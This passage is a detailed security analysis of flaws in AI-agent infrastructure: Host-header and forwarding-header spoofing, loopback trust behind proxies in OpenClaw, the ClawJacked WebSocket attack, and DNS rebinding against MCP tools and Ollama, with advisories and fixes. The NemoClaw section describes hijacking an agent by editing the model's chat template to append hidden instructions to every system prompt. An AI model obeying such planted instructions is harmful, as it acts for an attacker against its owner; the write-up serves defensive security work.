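SecWest's *BadHost* reports that X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing vLLM, a program for running language models. It lists vLLM, the model gateway LiteLLM and many MCP servers among the affected software. An application was vulnerable only if it based a security decision on the rebuilt address, so the title's phrase "most of the Python AI stack" is too broad if it means that all these services were open to attackers. X41 D-Sec did find several popular open-source projects that used the address this way, and in some of them the flaw let an attacker run code on the server.

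The maintainers scored the flaw 6.5, and X41 D-Sec scored it 7 under a newer version of the scoring system. SecWest writes that the discoverers consider it critical, although X41 D-Sec rates it high in its own advisory. Starlette has no protected pages of its own, so no single score could be right for every installation. X41 D-Sec accounted for this in its score by assigning all the damage to systems other than Starlette.

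X41 D-Sec contacted the maintainers on February 4, 2026. The maintainers proposed a patch on March 1 but did not release it until May 21, one day before the public advisory, so operators had little time to upgrade before the method became known. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2 and set a deadline of September 16 for fixing it. SecWest advises operators to rebuild containers as well, because they can still contain an old copy of Starlette after the host is upgraded.

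### Removing the header at a proxy

A common stopgap is to put a reverse proxy in front of the server and have it delete the dangerous header from incoming requests. SentinelOne suggests this for Flowise. It works when every outside request has to pass through the proxy and no legitimate outside client needs the header. A header that one server behind the proxy sends to another can meet both conditions.

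Deleting Flowise's header at the proxy would probably break the browser interface. If the interface relies on the header, Flowise would send every logged-in user to the API-key check and refuse them, as it refused the second request in the advisory's test. Programs with API keys would keep working, so an operator who could manage without the browser interface might accept this for a few days. Exempting browsers would reopen the hole, because an impostor with an ordinary account sends the same header and the same kind of session cookie as the real interface, and the proxy can't distinguish the two.

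Deleting the header also doesn't protect against requests that bypass the proxy. Another machine on the internal network or a program on the same computer may be able to connect directly to Flowise's port. OpenClaw's owner header is the extreme case, because local programs sent it over loopback and an internet-facing proxy would never have seen it.

The stopgap is more promising for OpenClaw's scopes header, since the affected installations already used a proxy. Operators should remove the rule after upgrading to 2026.5.18, because the header then limits a client's permissions, and deleting it could leave the client with more than it asked for. Deleting a header would not stop the token-rotation flaw, where the caller supplied the scopes as part of a command.

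Web servers need the Host header, so a proxy can't simply delete it, but it can reject a malformed one. X41 D-Sec names nginx and Apache as proxies that do this, and SecWest adds Cloudflare. The maintainers say in their advisory that this defense works only if the proxy rejects or corrects the malformed value before forwarding the request, and the application doesn't trust another host header that an attacker can control, such as X-Forwarded-Host, where a proxy normally records the host name the client requested.

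SecWest points out that developers often run AI services on laboratory and office networks without a proxy, so those services lack the protection common on public websites. It also advises operators whose proxies accept HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, to test how those proxies handle a malformed Host header before relying on them.

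## Reverse proxies that make remote callers look local

A reverse proxy can filter out a dangerous header, but if it runs on the same machine as the gateway, it also makes every outside request appear to come from 127.0.0.1. Some of OpenClaw's code relied on loopback trust, which means it gave extra rights to connections from a loopback address, so behind such a proxy it gave those rights to outside callers too.

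### Two connections instead of one

Suppose the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1, port 18789, and its owner wants to reach it from a phone. The owner installs nginx, a web server and proxy, on the same machine. The machine's public address is 198.51.100.20, and the caller is a stranger at 203.0.113.7.

| Step | Source of the connection | Destination | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
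| The stranger connects to nginx | 203.0.113.7, port 51000 | 198.51.100.20, port 443 | Nginx learns the stranger's address |
| Nginx connects to the gateway | 127.0.0.1, port 40000 | 127.0.0.1, port 18789 | The gateway learns only that a program on its own machine has connected |

The stranger's connection ends at nginx, which opens a second connection to the gateway and copies the request into it. The operating system gives the second connection a loopback source address because its destination is a loopback address. Nginx can't normally use the stranger's address as the source, because the gateway would then send its replies to the stranger instead of nginx.

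The gateway correctly reads the connection's source address, but that address belongs to nginx, not the remote caller. The gateway would receive the same address if the owner connected directly from a browser on the same machine, so the remote caller looks local without having forged anything.

Tunnel services such as Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok also make remote callers look local. A program on the owner's machine connects out to the provider, which sends public requests back over that connection. The program then passes them to the gateway over loopback. The owner doesn't have to open a port on the router, so they can easily forget that outsiders can reach the gateway.

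Careful operators are quite likely to have this setup. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* recommends using a proxy to handle encryption on internet-facing installations, and says the gateway can stay on loopback behind it. This stops strangers from connecting to the gateway directly, but it also means a loopback address no longer shows whether a caller is local.

Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, reported in January that an investigation had found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, exposed on the public internet. Some panels treated internet connections that came through a proxy as local and approved them automatically. The count covers all the exposed panels, so it doesn't show how many had this fault.

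### BlueBubbles: a password that local requests didn't need

BlueBubbles is a program that relays iMessages from a Mac to other devices, and OpenClaw has an optional plugin for it. When a message arrives, BlueBubbles sends it to a webhook, a web address where one service receives notifications from another. Anyone who finds the address can send requests to it, so the operator sets a password.

According to OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), OpenClaw's BlueBubbles plugin accepted any request from a loopback address without a password (CVE-2026-29613), so outsiders could get in through nginx, ngrok, Cloudflare Tunnel or the sharing features of Tailscale, a private-network service. The exception presumably suited owners who ran BlueBubbles and the gateway on the same Mac. The vulnerability affected only installations where the plugin was on and its webhook was reachable through a proxy.

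An impostor could send the agent fake messages and reactions. This is less than full access to the control plane, but an OpenClaw agent acts on instructions it receives in messages. The adapter's list of permitted senders may not have stopped this, because the sender's details presumably arrive in the same notification as the message, and an impostor who knew the owner's phone number could probably have included it.

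The advisory scores the flaw 5.9, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) scores it 7.5 under the same version of the scoring system. GitLab rates the attack as easier and records a loss of confidentiality, whereas the advisory records a loss of integrity. Integrity fits better because the flaw let in false messages and didn't directly reveal any information.

Another researcher reported the same flaw separately. The resulting advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pchc-86f6-8758* (2026), adds that the webhook accepted loopback requests with a wrong password as well as those with none. It also advises operators to set a password, but a password can't have protected them until they upgraded from a vulnerable version.

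The first advisory lists 2026.2.12 as the repaired version and the second lists 2026.2.13, but both refer to the same two code changes. The first change removed the loopback exception. The second, planned for the following release, made the gateway refuse any webhook without a password if its headers showed that it had come through a proxy. Operators should therefore treat 2026.2.13 as the minimum. GitLab's *GHSA-5mx2-2mgw-x8rm* (2026) describes a route for webhooks without a password that remained after these changes and could still admit unauthenticated events behind some proxies. OpenClaw removed that route in a change it announced on March 3.

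### Similar exceptions for Twilio and Canvas

OpenClaw's voice-call plugin had a loopback exception for a different reason. The telephone service Twilio signs its webhook requests, and each signature covers the public URL that Twilio sent the request to. Behind an ngrok tunnel, the gateway received the request at a local address, so genuine signatures failed the check. OpenClaw offered users of ngrok's free tier an option to accept loopback requests without a valid signature. With this option on, anyone who found the public URL could send fake call events, because every request through the tunnel came from loopback.

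The option was off by default, and OpenClaw fixed the flaw, which GitLab lists as *CVE-2026-29606* (2026), in version 2026.2.14. According to OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026), the option now only lets the gateway read the public address from the headers the tunnel adds. The gateway then checks the signature against that address. This solves the original problem without an exception, and an impostor who writes a false address in the header still needs a matching signature.

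Suwansathit and colleagues count ten OpenClaw advisories about webhook authentication, many of which involve deliberate exceptions for loopback or proxies. They note that the documentation called the Twilio option "less secure", although it turned the check off for all outside callers. The developers knew about the exception but seem not to have considered who would connect from loopback once a tunnel was running.

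Canvas, the part of OpenClaw in which an agent displays web pages to its user, had a similar exception (CVE-2026-35634). Canvas requests were supposed to require a bearer token or a permission attached to a connected node. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6MQC-JQH6-X8FC* (2026), the authorization function first checked whether a request was local and direct, and if so approved it without checking either credential. OpenClaw removed that shortcut in version 2026.3.23 and added an automated test that fails if Canvas accepts a loopback request without a credential.

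The advisory scores this flaw as exploitable over a network, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-35634* (2026) scores it 5.1 as a local attack. The local rating seems right for most installations, since "direct" was meant to exclude requests that had come through a proxy. But the gateway can recognize such requests only if the proxy adds headers to them, and a tunnel that copies raw data without reading it, as the remote-login program SSH can do, adds none.

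### Reading X-Forwarded-For

Most web proxies can record the address they hide, usually in a header called X-Forwarded-For. This header holds a comma-separated list of addresses, and each proxy adds the address from which it received the request to the end.

The caller can send this header too. A proxy that appends to the list keeps whatever was already there, so the left part of the list may be the caller's own invention. Suppose the stranger at 203.0.113.7 writes a false entry, 192.168.1.20, which looks like an address on a home network. The request passes through an outer proxy at 10.0.0.5 and then through nginx on the gateway's machine:

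```
The stranger sends:         192.168.1.20
The outer proxy passes on:  192.168.1.20, 203.0.113.7
Nginx passes on:            192.168.1.20, 203.0.113.7, 10.0.0.5
```

A gateway that takes the leftmost address as the caller's gets the false one. To find the real one, it has to start from the connection itself and work through the list from the right, for as long as it recognizes each address as one of its own proxies:

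```
address = source address of the connection
entries = the list in X-Forwarded-For

while address is a known proxy:
    if entries is empty:  stop, the caller is unknown
    address = last entry, which is then removed

caller = address
```

In the example, the connection comes from 127.0.0.1, which is nginx. The last entry in the list is 10.0.0.5, the outer proxy. The entry before it is 203.0.113.7, which isn't a known proxy, so the gateway stops there and never reaches the false entry. If the list runs out before the gateway finds an address that isn't a known proxy, the caller's address is still unknown, and the gateway shouldn't treat the caller as local.

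This method works only if every known proxy adds a truthful entry and the list of known proxies contains only proxies. If an operator lists all the addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255, a caller at 10.0.0.77 counts as a proxy. The gateway then reads the next entry to the left and accepts what that caller wrote there. OpenClaw therefore tells operators to list the exact addresses of their proxies, not whole networks.

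With a single proxy, it is simpler for the proxy to overwrite the header instead of adding to it, which OpenClaw also recommends. The list then has only one entry, so reading it from either end gives the same result.

### How forwarding headers misled OpenClaw

According to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.21 wrongly took the leftmost value in the list whenever a request came from a configured proxy. A caller could use a false address to appear to be on a private network. A caller could also evade the limit on failed logins by claiming a new address each time, because the gateway counted failures by address. Operators whose proxy overwrote the header were safe, which is partly why OpenClaw rated the flaw as moderate.

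The voice-call plugin also trusted forwarding headers too readily. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes CVE-2026-28465, a webhook verification bypass that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.3. The recommended fix was to ignore forwarding headers unless the operator explicitly trusts them.

A month after OpenClaw dealt with the leftmost value, it fixed CVE-2026-35656. GCVE's *GHSA-844J-XRRQ-WGH4* (2026) reports that a gateway with a list of trusted proxies could accept a forged loopback address in the header as the caller's address. The advisory doesn't include an explanation of how the forged entry got through. A proxy may have passed the header on without adding to it, which would have made the caller's entry the rightmost as well.

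Since version 2026.3.22, the gateway has ignored loopback addresses in forwarding headers. This discards very little useful information, because a loopback address only has meaning on the machine that uses it. If a proxy on another computer reports 127.0.0.1, the address refers to a program on the proxy's computer, not the gateway's.

VulnCheck's *XFF Loopback Spoofing Bypass in Canvas Authentication and Rate Limiter* describes how remote attackers could bypass both Canvas authentication and the limit on attempts by forging a loopback address in the X-Forwarded-For header. Canvas admitted local callers without a credential, and the header let remote callers pass as local, so this exception looks more serious than its own score suggests. Version 2026.3.22 stopped remote callers from using the header this way, and 2026.3.23 removed the exception for local callers.

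CVE-2026-53817 had more lasting consequences. It affected device pairing through the Control UI, where a caller that appeared local could avoid the owner's approval. According to Corgea, a caller could fake its location and obtain a device token with administrative rights. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.22.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026), the attack worked only on gateways that were reachable on a local network or shared one token among Control UI users, and only for callers who could already reach the pairing step. A colleague with temporary access, for example, might have used it to get a device token. The owner might later replace the shared token and assume that the colleague's access had ended, but the device token would keep working until the owner removed the paired device. Operators who ran an affected version should check their list of paired devices after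 upgrading.

OpenClaw's advisory doesn't specify what information callers could fake. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817* identifies it as the connection's source address and the forwarding headers, which the gateway did not compare with each other. This is plausible, but SecureLayer7 inferred it from OpenClaw's later documentation. SecureLayer7 also doesn't specify whether the gateway accepted a forged header on a remote connection or ignored a genuine one on a connection from a local proxy.

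### Using a header only to remove trust

According to SecureLayer7, the fixed gateway accepts a pairing request as local only if the connection comes from loopback and no forwarding header contradicts this. OpenClaw documents a similar rule for its other local exceptions. If a loopback request has any of the usual forwarding headers, the gateway does not treat it as a direct local request, whatever address the header contains.

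Using a forwarding header only to deny local trust is much safer than using it to find the caller's true address. An impostor who adds the header only loses rights, and one who comes through an ordinary proxy can't stop the proxy from adding it. The rule fails with proxies and tunnels that add no header, so it is a useful extra check for a gateway that still makes exceptions for local callers, but it doesn't replace a credential.

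OpenClaw's guide to proxies describes a narrower rule, which counts only three specific headers as signs of a remote caller, and only if they point to a caller somewhere else. Under that rule, a request with a forged local address in the header might still pass as local. The broader rule treats the presence of a header as enough, so it doesn't depend on anything the caller wrote.

### Identity headers that any local program could send

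A proxy can tell the gateway who the caller is as well as where the request came from. Organizations often have a proxy that handles logins for many internal services, and OpenClaw can rely on such a proxy in what it calls trusted-proxy mode. OpenClaw describes the process in these steps:

1. The user logs in at the proxy.
2. The proxy adds a header with the user's name or email address and passes the request on.
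3. The gateway checks that the connection comes from an address on its list of trusted proxies.
4. The gateway reads the user's name from the header and, if the operator has set a list of permitted users, looks for the name there.

Rlogin relied on the same combination of an address and a supplied name. The method is sound only if nothing except the proxy can connect from the proxy's address. A proxy on the same machine doesn't meet this condition, because the operator has to put 127.0.0.1 on the trusted list and every other program on the machine can connect from that address too.

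CVE-2026-53832 resulted from this. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026), a program on the gateway's machine with access to the gateway's port could send the identity headers that the proxy was supposed to send. The gateway then treated the program as the user named in the header, who could be an operator. As with Flowise's internal header, anyone who could reach the server directly could copy the identity header.

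The other controls did not help much. A list of permitted users does not stop a caller who can put a permitted name in the request header. In trusted-proxy mode, Control UI sessions can also connect without a paired device, so there was no signature to check.

Under OpenClaw's trust model, the flaw is minor on a single owner's laptop. But trusted-proxy mode is mainly for installations with several users, where someone might have an account on the server but no right to use the gateway. NVD's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026) describes such local callers assuming an operator's identity. GitLab scores the flaw 8.8 and marks it as exploitable over a network, which fits poorly with a description of local callers. Corgea lists a score of 7.7.

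### What the repair requires of the operator

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18. Trusted-proxy mode now refuses identity headers from loopback connections unless the operator turns on the allowLoopback setting. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* reports that the patch introduced this setting. Programs on the gateway's machine that don't go through the proxy must use a separate password.

This is a good default, but upgrading breaks existing setups that have a proxy on the same machine. Operators can get them working again by turning on allowLoopback, but that also brings back the original weakness. OpenClaw acknowledges that the setting makes it trust every local process as much as the proxy.

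OpenClaw suggests limiting that risk with required headers. The operator names one or more headers that the proxy always adds, and the gateway refuses any request without them. The documentation describes checking only that these headers are present. One of its suggested headers, x-forwarded-proto, normally records whether the user's connection was encrypted, and any local program can set it. In principle, required headers would solve the problem if the gateway also checked that one of them contained a value only the proxy could produce.

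Its other suggestion is more promising. Some proxies add a signed statement of who the user is. Pomerium, which OpenClaw uses as an example, sends one as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for signed claims. A local program can't produce a valid signature without the proxy's private key, but the signature protects the gateway only if the gateway verifies it. In OpenClaw's Pomerium example, the gateway takes the user's email address from a separate, unsigned header and only requires the signed header to be present. If the gateway doesn't check further, a local program could meet that requirement by sending a meaningless value in that header.

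A firmer solution is to move the proxy to another machine or to a container with its own network address. The operator can then list that address and block connections from everywhere else. SecureLayer7 also suggests giving the proxy its own loopback address, such as 127.0.0.2. This alone would do little on Linux, where any program can normally use any loopback address.

### When a proxy's identity headers are sound

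Most of the conditions appear in OpenClaw's checklist, and they apply equally to other agent frameworks. A gateway can rely on an unsigned identity header if all of the following are true:

1. The proxy authenticates every user itself. A proxy that only handles encryption or spreads requests among several servers knows nothing about who is calling.
2. The proxy deletes or overwrites any identity header that the client sent, on every route. That includes the opening request of a WebSocket connection, which some proxies handle separately.
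3. Nothing can reach the gateway except through the proxy. A firewall has to block other machines, and local programs need to be unable to connect as well.
4. The gateway accepts the header only from the proxy's exact address, and no other program can connect from that address.

The first two conditions concern what the proxy does, and the gateway can't check them. The last two are hard to meet on a shared machine, so OpenClaw's refusal of loopback proxies is sensible. If the gateway verified a signed statement, it wouldn't need the last two conditions to identify the user, because a program that bypassed the proxy couldn't sign for a user. The statement would still have to be meant for this gateway and valid only for a short time, or somebody could reuse a copy.

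Even a sound identity header only establishes who the user is. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an HTTP request in trusted-proxy mode can declare its own scopes, including operator.admin. If the operator sets no list of permitted users, the gateway admits everyone the proxy has logged in, which in a company could be every employee. Operators should set the list and limit it to people they would trust with the whole gateway. OpenClaw's audit tool reports trusted-proxy mode as a critical finding even when the operator has configured it correctly, as a reminder that the gateway's security depends on the proxy.

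An operator can test two of the conditions without special tools. A request sent directly to the gateway's port should fail, even if it has an identity header, both from another machine and from the gateway's own. A request sent through the proxy with a made-up name in the header should reach the gateway with the name of the user who logged in.

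## Web pages that reach agent services on the visitor's own machine

Like a proxy on the owner's machine, the owner's browser can pass on a stranger's requests. It runs code from the websites the owner visits, and when that code connects to 127.0.0.1, the gateway receives an ordinary loopback connection. A page the owner opens may therefore be able to reach a gateway that listens only on loopback, even on a laptop behind a home router with no public address or tunnel.

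### The same-origin policy and its gap

Browsers use the same-origin policy to limit what one website's code can do to another. An origin is a scheme (http or https), a host name and a port, so the same host on two ports counts as two origins. A script can read any response from its own page's origin. When it requests something from another origin, the browser withholds the response unless the server includes headers that permit the page to read it. This system is called Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS). For less ordinary requests, such as deletions, the browser first checks with the server that it accepts them, and doesn't send the request if it doesn't.

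A web service on loopback therefore has some protection even if its developer never thought about hostile websites. A page can send it simple requests but can't read the responses.

WebSocket connections lack this protection. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) explains that the browser doesn't ask the server for permission in advance or look for it in the reply. The browser only adds an Origin header containing the page's origin and leaves the decision to the server. If the server ignores the header, the page gets a two-way connection on which it can send commands and read the results.

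A web page's script can set OpenClaw's owner header but not the Origin header, which the browser writes. A hostile page therefore can't pass itself off as the gateway's own control page, and a server can accept connections only from pages on a short list of origins. The server still needs a credential from every caller, because the Origin header doesn't show who is using the browser, and programs other than browsers can forge it.

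### ClawJacked: three exceptions for local callers

OpenClaw's gateway did check the Origin header in February 2026, but not for every client. This was one of three weaknesses that researchers at the identity-security company Oasis Security combined in an attack that became known as ClawJacked. It affected every version up to 2026.2.24, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.2.25. Luz describes how each weakness helped a hostile page:

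1. Every client states its type when it connects. The gateway checked the Origin header only for clients that called themselves the Control UI or the web chat. A page could call itself the command-line client, and the gateway then ignored the Origin header that the browser had added.
2. The gateway normally allows ten password attempts a minute and locks the caller out for five minutes after that. It exempted loopback connections, so it neither counted nor limited a page's wrong guesses.
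3. A new device normally needs the owner's approval. The gateway approved new devices from loopback without asking, so a page with the right password could register as a trusted device.

All three exceptions are understandable. The first exempts the command-line client, for which an origin check seemed unnecessary because it doesn't run in a browser and has no website to report. The other two spare owners trouble with their own tools on their own machine. The error in the first was letting the caller's description of itself determine whether the gateway checked the origin, which is better evidence. Flowise made a similar error by letting a header determine which credential the server checked.

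The gateway's signature requirement didn't help either. The page's script had to sign a fresh nonce on each attempt, and it did so with a key it had just generated. The gateway trusted that key only because the connection came from loopback.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports a test that ran the whole sequence from an unrelated website. The test page guessed the password, connected with administrative rights and exchanged messages with the user's agent, while the user saw nothing unusual.

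### How long the guessing takes

In Luz's laboratory test, a browser script made more than 300 password guesses a second. At 300 a second, trying a list of 100,000 passwords takes about five and a half minutes.

Under the normal limit, an attacker who guesses ten passwords and then waits out the lockout needs between five and six minutes for each group of ten. The same list then takes 50,000 to 60,000 minutes, which is roughly five to six weeks. A patient attacker could do better by making nine guesses a minute and never triggering the lockout:

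| Passwords on the list | No limit, 300 guesses a second | Ten guesses, then a lockout | Nine guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a second | About an hour | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | About four days | 19 hours |
| 100,000 | Five and a half minutes | Five to six weeks | Eight days |

These times are for trying a whole list, and an attacker guesses a password near the top much sooner. The limit therefore can't protect someone who uses one of the hundred most common passwords. It protects less common passwords better, mainly because the hostile page has to stay open throughout the attack, and few people leave an unfamiliar page open for a week.

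A random token is hard to guess even without a limit on attempts. Eight random characters, drawn from upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, allow about 218 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 300 a second would take about 23,000 years. For a token of 128 random bits, a common minimum for such secrets, it would take about 10²⁸ years. A password that a person makes up can be just as long and still be guessed in minutes, because people tend to choose words, names and familiar patterns, which attackers try first.

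OpenClaw's gateway accepts either a token or a password, so the attack threatened only owners who had chosen a guessable password. OpenClaw makes this point in its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), and calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". That description is fairer than Oasis Security's claim that any website could take over a developer's agent.

The severity scores reflect the same uncertainty. OSV lists 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.7 under CVSS 4.0, partly because the two scores describe different attacks. The higher score describes a network attack in which the victim has to open a page, which matches what Oasis Security did. The lower score describes a local attacker who already has some rights, and it counts no effect on confidentiality, although an intruder could read the owner's conversations.

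### How OpenClaw closed the gap

OpenClaw released the fix within a day of the report. According to OSV, the gateway now checks the origin of browser clients that connect to it directly, whatever client type they declare. It also limits failed password attempts from browsers, even on loopback, and no longer automatically pairs any browser client except the Control UI.

All three changes require the gateway to recognize a browser. It can do this from the Origin header because a page can't remove that header. OpenClaw therefore uses the header to withdraw the privileges of a local connection, as it does with forwarding headers from proxies.

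The fix addresses browsers, not loopback trust in general. According to OpenClaw's description of the changes, a program that connects without an Origin header keeps the old exemptions, so another user's program on the same computer could presumably still guess a weak password at full speed. Owners who use a password should replace it with a random token, or at least a long random password.

### CVE-2026-25253 was a different flaw

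Several papers and reports confuse ClawJacked with CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw from a month earlier that also began with a visit to a web page. In the earlier case, the owner's browser sent the gateway's token to the attacker, who therefore didn't have to guess anything.

The mistake was in the Control UI, which can connect to a gateway at another address and accepted that address from the link that opened the page. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the company that reported the flaw, describes how the page saved the new address, connected to it immediately and included the stored token in its first message. Opening a link that contained the address of an attacker's server therefore sent the token to the attacker.

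If the gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could then log in directly. Most gateways listened only on loopback, so depthfirst added a second step: a hostile page used the victim's browser to open a WebSocket to the local gateway and presented the stolen token. This worked because the gateway did not check origins at that time, so the partial check that Luz found in late February must have been added later.

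OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the Control UI now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. The two flaws differ in most respects that matter to an operator:

| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mistake was | The Control UI trusted an address in a link | The gateway made exceptions for loopback connections |
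| How the attacker got a credential | The Control UI sent the stored token | The page guessed a password |
| Whether a long random token helped | No | Yes |
| Fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| What to do besides upgrading | Replace the token | Replace a weak password and check the list of paired devices |

Li and colleagues merge the two flaws in their catalogue of OpenClaw's flaws, calling CVE-2026-25253 ClawJacked and attributing it to the missing limit on guesses. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) also uses the wrong name, but it correctly describes the link and stolen token involved in the earlier flaw. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25253 as an exemption from authentication for requests from 127.0.0.1. That description fits neither flaw, since the gateway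 required a token or password in both.

The dates probably explain some of this. The US vulnerability database published CVE-2026-25253 on February 1 (NVD's *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026), so it was already well known when Oasis Security announced its ClawJacked findings on February 26. ClawJacked had no CVE number to cite for another three weeks, because its number (GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025*, 2026) reached that database only on March 19.

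The confusion could leave an operator exposed, because someone who installed 2026.1.29 to fix CVE-2026-25253 would still have had the ClawJacked flaw. The confusion also exaggerates the evidence against loopback trust. The earlier flaw started with a page that trusted a link, and loopback was involved only when the attacker used the stolen token.

### DNS rebinding

The same-origin policy normally stops a web page from reading a local service's responses over ordinary HTTP, though not over WebSockets. DNS rebinding gets around this policy by making the local service appear to belong to the page's own origin. It exploits the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into network addresses, because a domain's owner can change the addresses its names lead to at any time.

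Suppose a service listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, and an attacker owns the domain attacker.example:

1. The attacker sets the domain to lead to their own server at 203.0.113.7.
2. The victim opens a page on that domain, at port 11434. The port has to match the local service's port, because it is part of the origin.
3. The attacker changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1.
4. The page's script requests something from attacker.example again. The browser looks up the name, gets the new address and connects to the victim's own machine.
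5. The local service answers. The scheme, host name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the answer as coming from the page's own origin and lets the script read it.

The browser applies the same-origin policy correctly throughout. The policy compares names, and the name hasn't changed, although it now leads to a different machine. The attacker controls which address the name resolves to, and needs no access to the victim's network or DNS settings. The rlogin flaw that Bellovin described was much the same, except that the attacker controlled the reverse lookup, from address to name.

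The Host header gives the attack away. The browser fills it in from the address the script asked for, and the script can't change it:

| | Where the connection goes | Host header |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 203.0.113.7 | attacker.example:11434 |
| After the change | 127.0.0.1 | attacker.example:11434 |
| A normal local request | 127.0.0.1 | localhost:11434 |

A local service can therefore accept requests only for listed names, such as localhost and 127.0.0.1. The attacker can't avoid this check by using localhost in the script's requests, because the browser would then treat the service as a different origin from the page and apply the same-origin policy again.

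Checking the Origin header against a fixed list also helps, but doesn't replace the Host check. Browsers usually omit the Origin header from simple requests to a page's own origin, which after DNS rebinding include requests to the local service. A server that only checks whether Origin and Host match doesn't stop the attack, because both contain the attacker's domain.

The Host check works only against browsers. Any other program can write "localhost" in the header, so the check can't replace authentication. The BadHost case is a more elaborate example.

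### MCP tools that left out the check

Developers use MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. It consists of a web page and a local proxy. The proxy can start programs on the developer's computer because MCP clients have to launch servers that communicate over stdio. Before version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, the proxy did not authenticate callers (CVE-2025-49596), so a hostile web page could make it start a program of the attacker's choice.

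A page could reach the proxy through DNS rebinding, but an attacker didn't need it. Without it, the same-origin policy would have kept the page from reading the proxy's response, but the program would already have started by then. The repaired version requires a session token, a secret the proxy creates when it starts, and checks which site a request comes from. The token is the more important change because it also stops local programs that don't have it.

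The official MCP libraries for TypeScript (CVE-2025-66414) and Python (CVE-2025-66416) had a related weakness. Both included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. If a developer used either library to run an HTTP server on localhost without authentication and kept the default settings, any website might have been able to call that server. Servers that used stdio were safe because a browser can't connect to them.

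The protection has been on by default since version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript library and version 1.23.0 of the Python library, both released in late 2025. It applies to servers that developers create in the usual way and run on a local address, but developers who build a server from the libraries' lower-level parts still have to configure it themselves. MCP's documentation already advised against running local HTTP servers without authentication, but that warning is easy to miss when the example code works without authentication.

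Better library defaults can't protect connections that don't use them. dbt-mcp, which gives agents access to the data-transformation service dbt, opened a second local server for logging in. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* (2026), the developers built this login server with FastAPI but didn't add FastAPI's ready-made Host check. Once the user had logged in, the server gave the user's dbt tokens to anyone who requested them, without requiring authentication.

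A website could collect the two tokens through DNS rebinding, and a program on the same machine could request them directly. The access token could be used immediately, and the refresh token could obtain new access tokens, letting a thief stay connected after the first one expired. The thief could use them to read or change the victim's projects, jobs and stored secrets. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.20.0. Upgrading doesn't revoke tokens that have already leaked, so users who suspect a theft should also revoke them at dbt.

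OSV lists the flaw's severity as 6.8 out of 10, partly because the attack is hard to carry out. This is consistent with DNS rebinding, which requires the victim to have logged in and then visit a malicious page while the helper is running. But a hostile program on the same machine needed only a single request.

### NemoClaw: a Host check that switched itself off

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on the user's own hardware, has no authentication on its port 11434 interface, but it does check the Host header. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack CVE-2024-28224* describes how a web page could once use DNS rebinding to make Ollama read files on the victim's computer and send them to an attacker. In August 2026, researchers reported that NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool that installs OpenClaw in a sandbox, was running Ollama in a way that disabled the Host header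 check (CVE-2026-65105).

The problem began with NemoClaw's sandbox, a container from which the agent can't reach the host's loopback address. According to *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), NemoClaw got around this limit by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which makes a server listen on all of a machine's network addresses. Ollama skips the Host check whenever it listens on anything but loopback, presumably because an operator who opens it to other machines may want them to call it by any name.

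The only remaining protection was Ollama's CORS check, which accepts a request if it has no Origin header or if its Origin and Host headers match. After rebinding, the headers match, so a page could use every function of the interface. Other devices on the same network could connect to Ollama directly, without rebinding. NemoClaw displayed a message that it was using Ollama on localhost, which was true but gave the impression that nothing else could reach Ollama.

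Itach and Luz tried to turn access to the model into control over the agent by changing the model's chat template, which converts the agent's list of messages into the single text that the model reads. They used the template because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt (standing instructions), which overrides any that a caller stores with the model in Ollama. An attacker can edit the template so that it adds a sentence to every system prompt. OpenClaw still sends the right instructions, but the model receives them with the attacker's sentence added.

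In the demonstration, a user sent the agent the same message before and after visiting the attacker's page, and the second reply contained a marker that the hidden instruction specified. The test shows that the change outlasts the visit and affects every program that uses the model. Because the marker was harmless, the test doesn't show how reliably a model would follow an instruction to do damage.

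The sandbox limited what the agent could do to the host's files, but the attacker didn't have to break out of it. The attacker changed the model from outside the sandbox, and the agent kept access to all the accounts and tools its owner had connected.

ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed the problem in NemoClaw 0.0.35 for macOS and Linux, but that Windows installations were still vulnerable in late August. This source is a machine-written summary of a press report, so Windows users should check Nvidia's own notices for the current status. Closing the network access doesn't repair a template that somebody has already changed. An operator who ran an affected version can compare the model's template with the original or reinstall the model.

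### How browsers restrict access to local addresses

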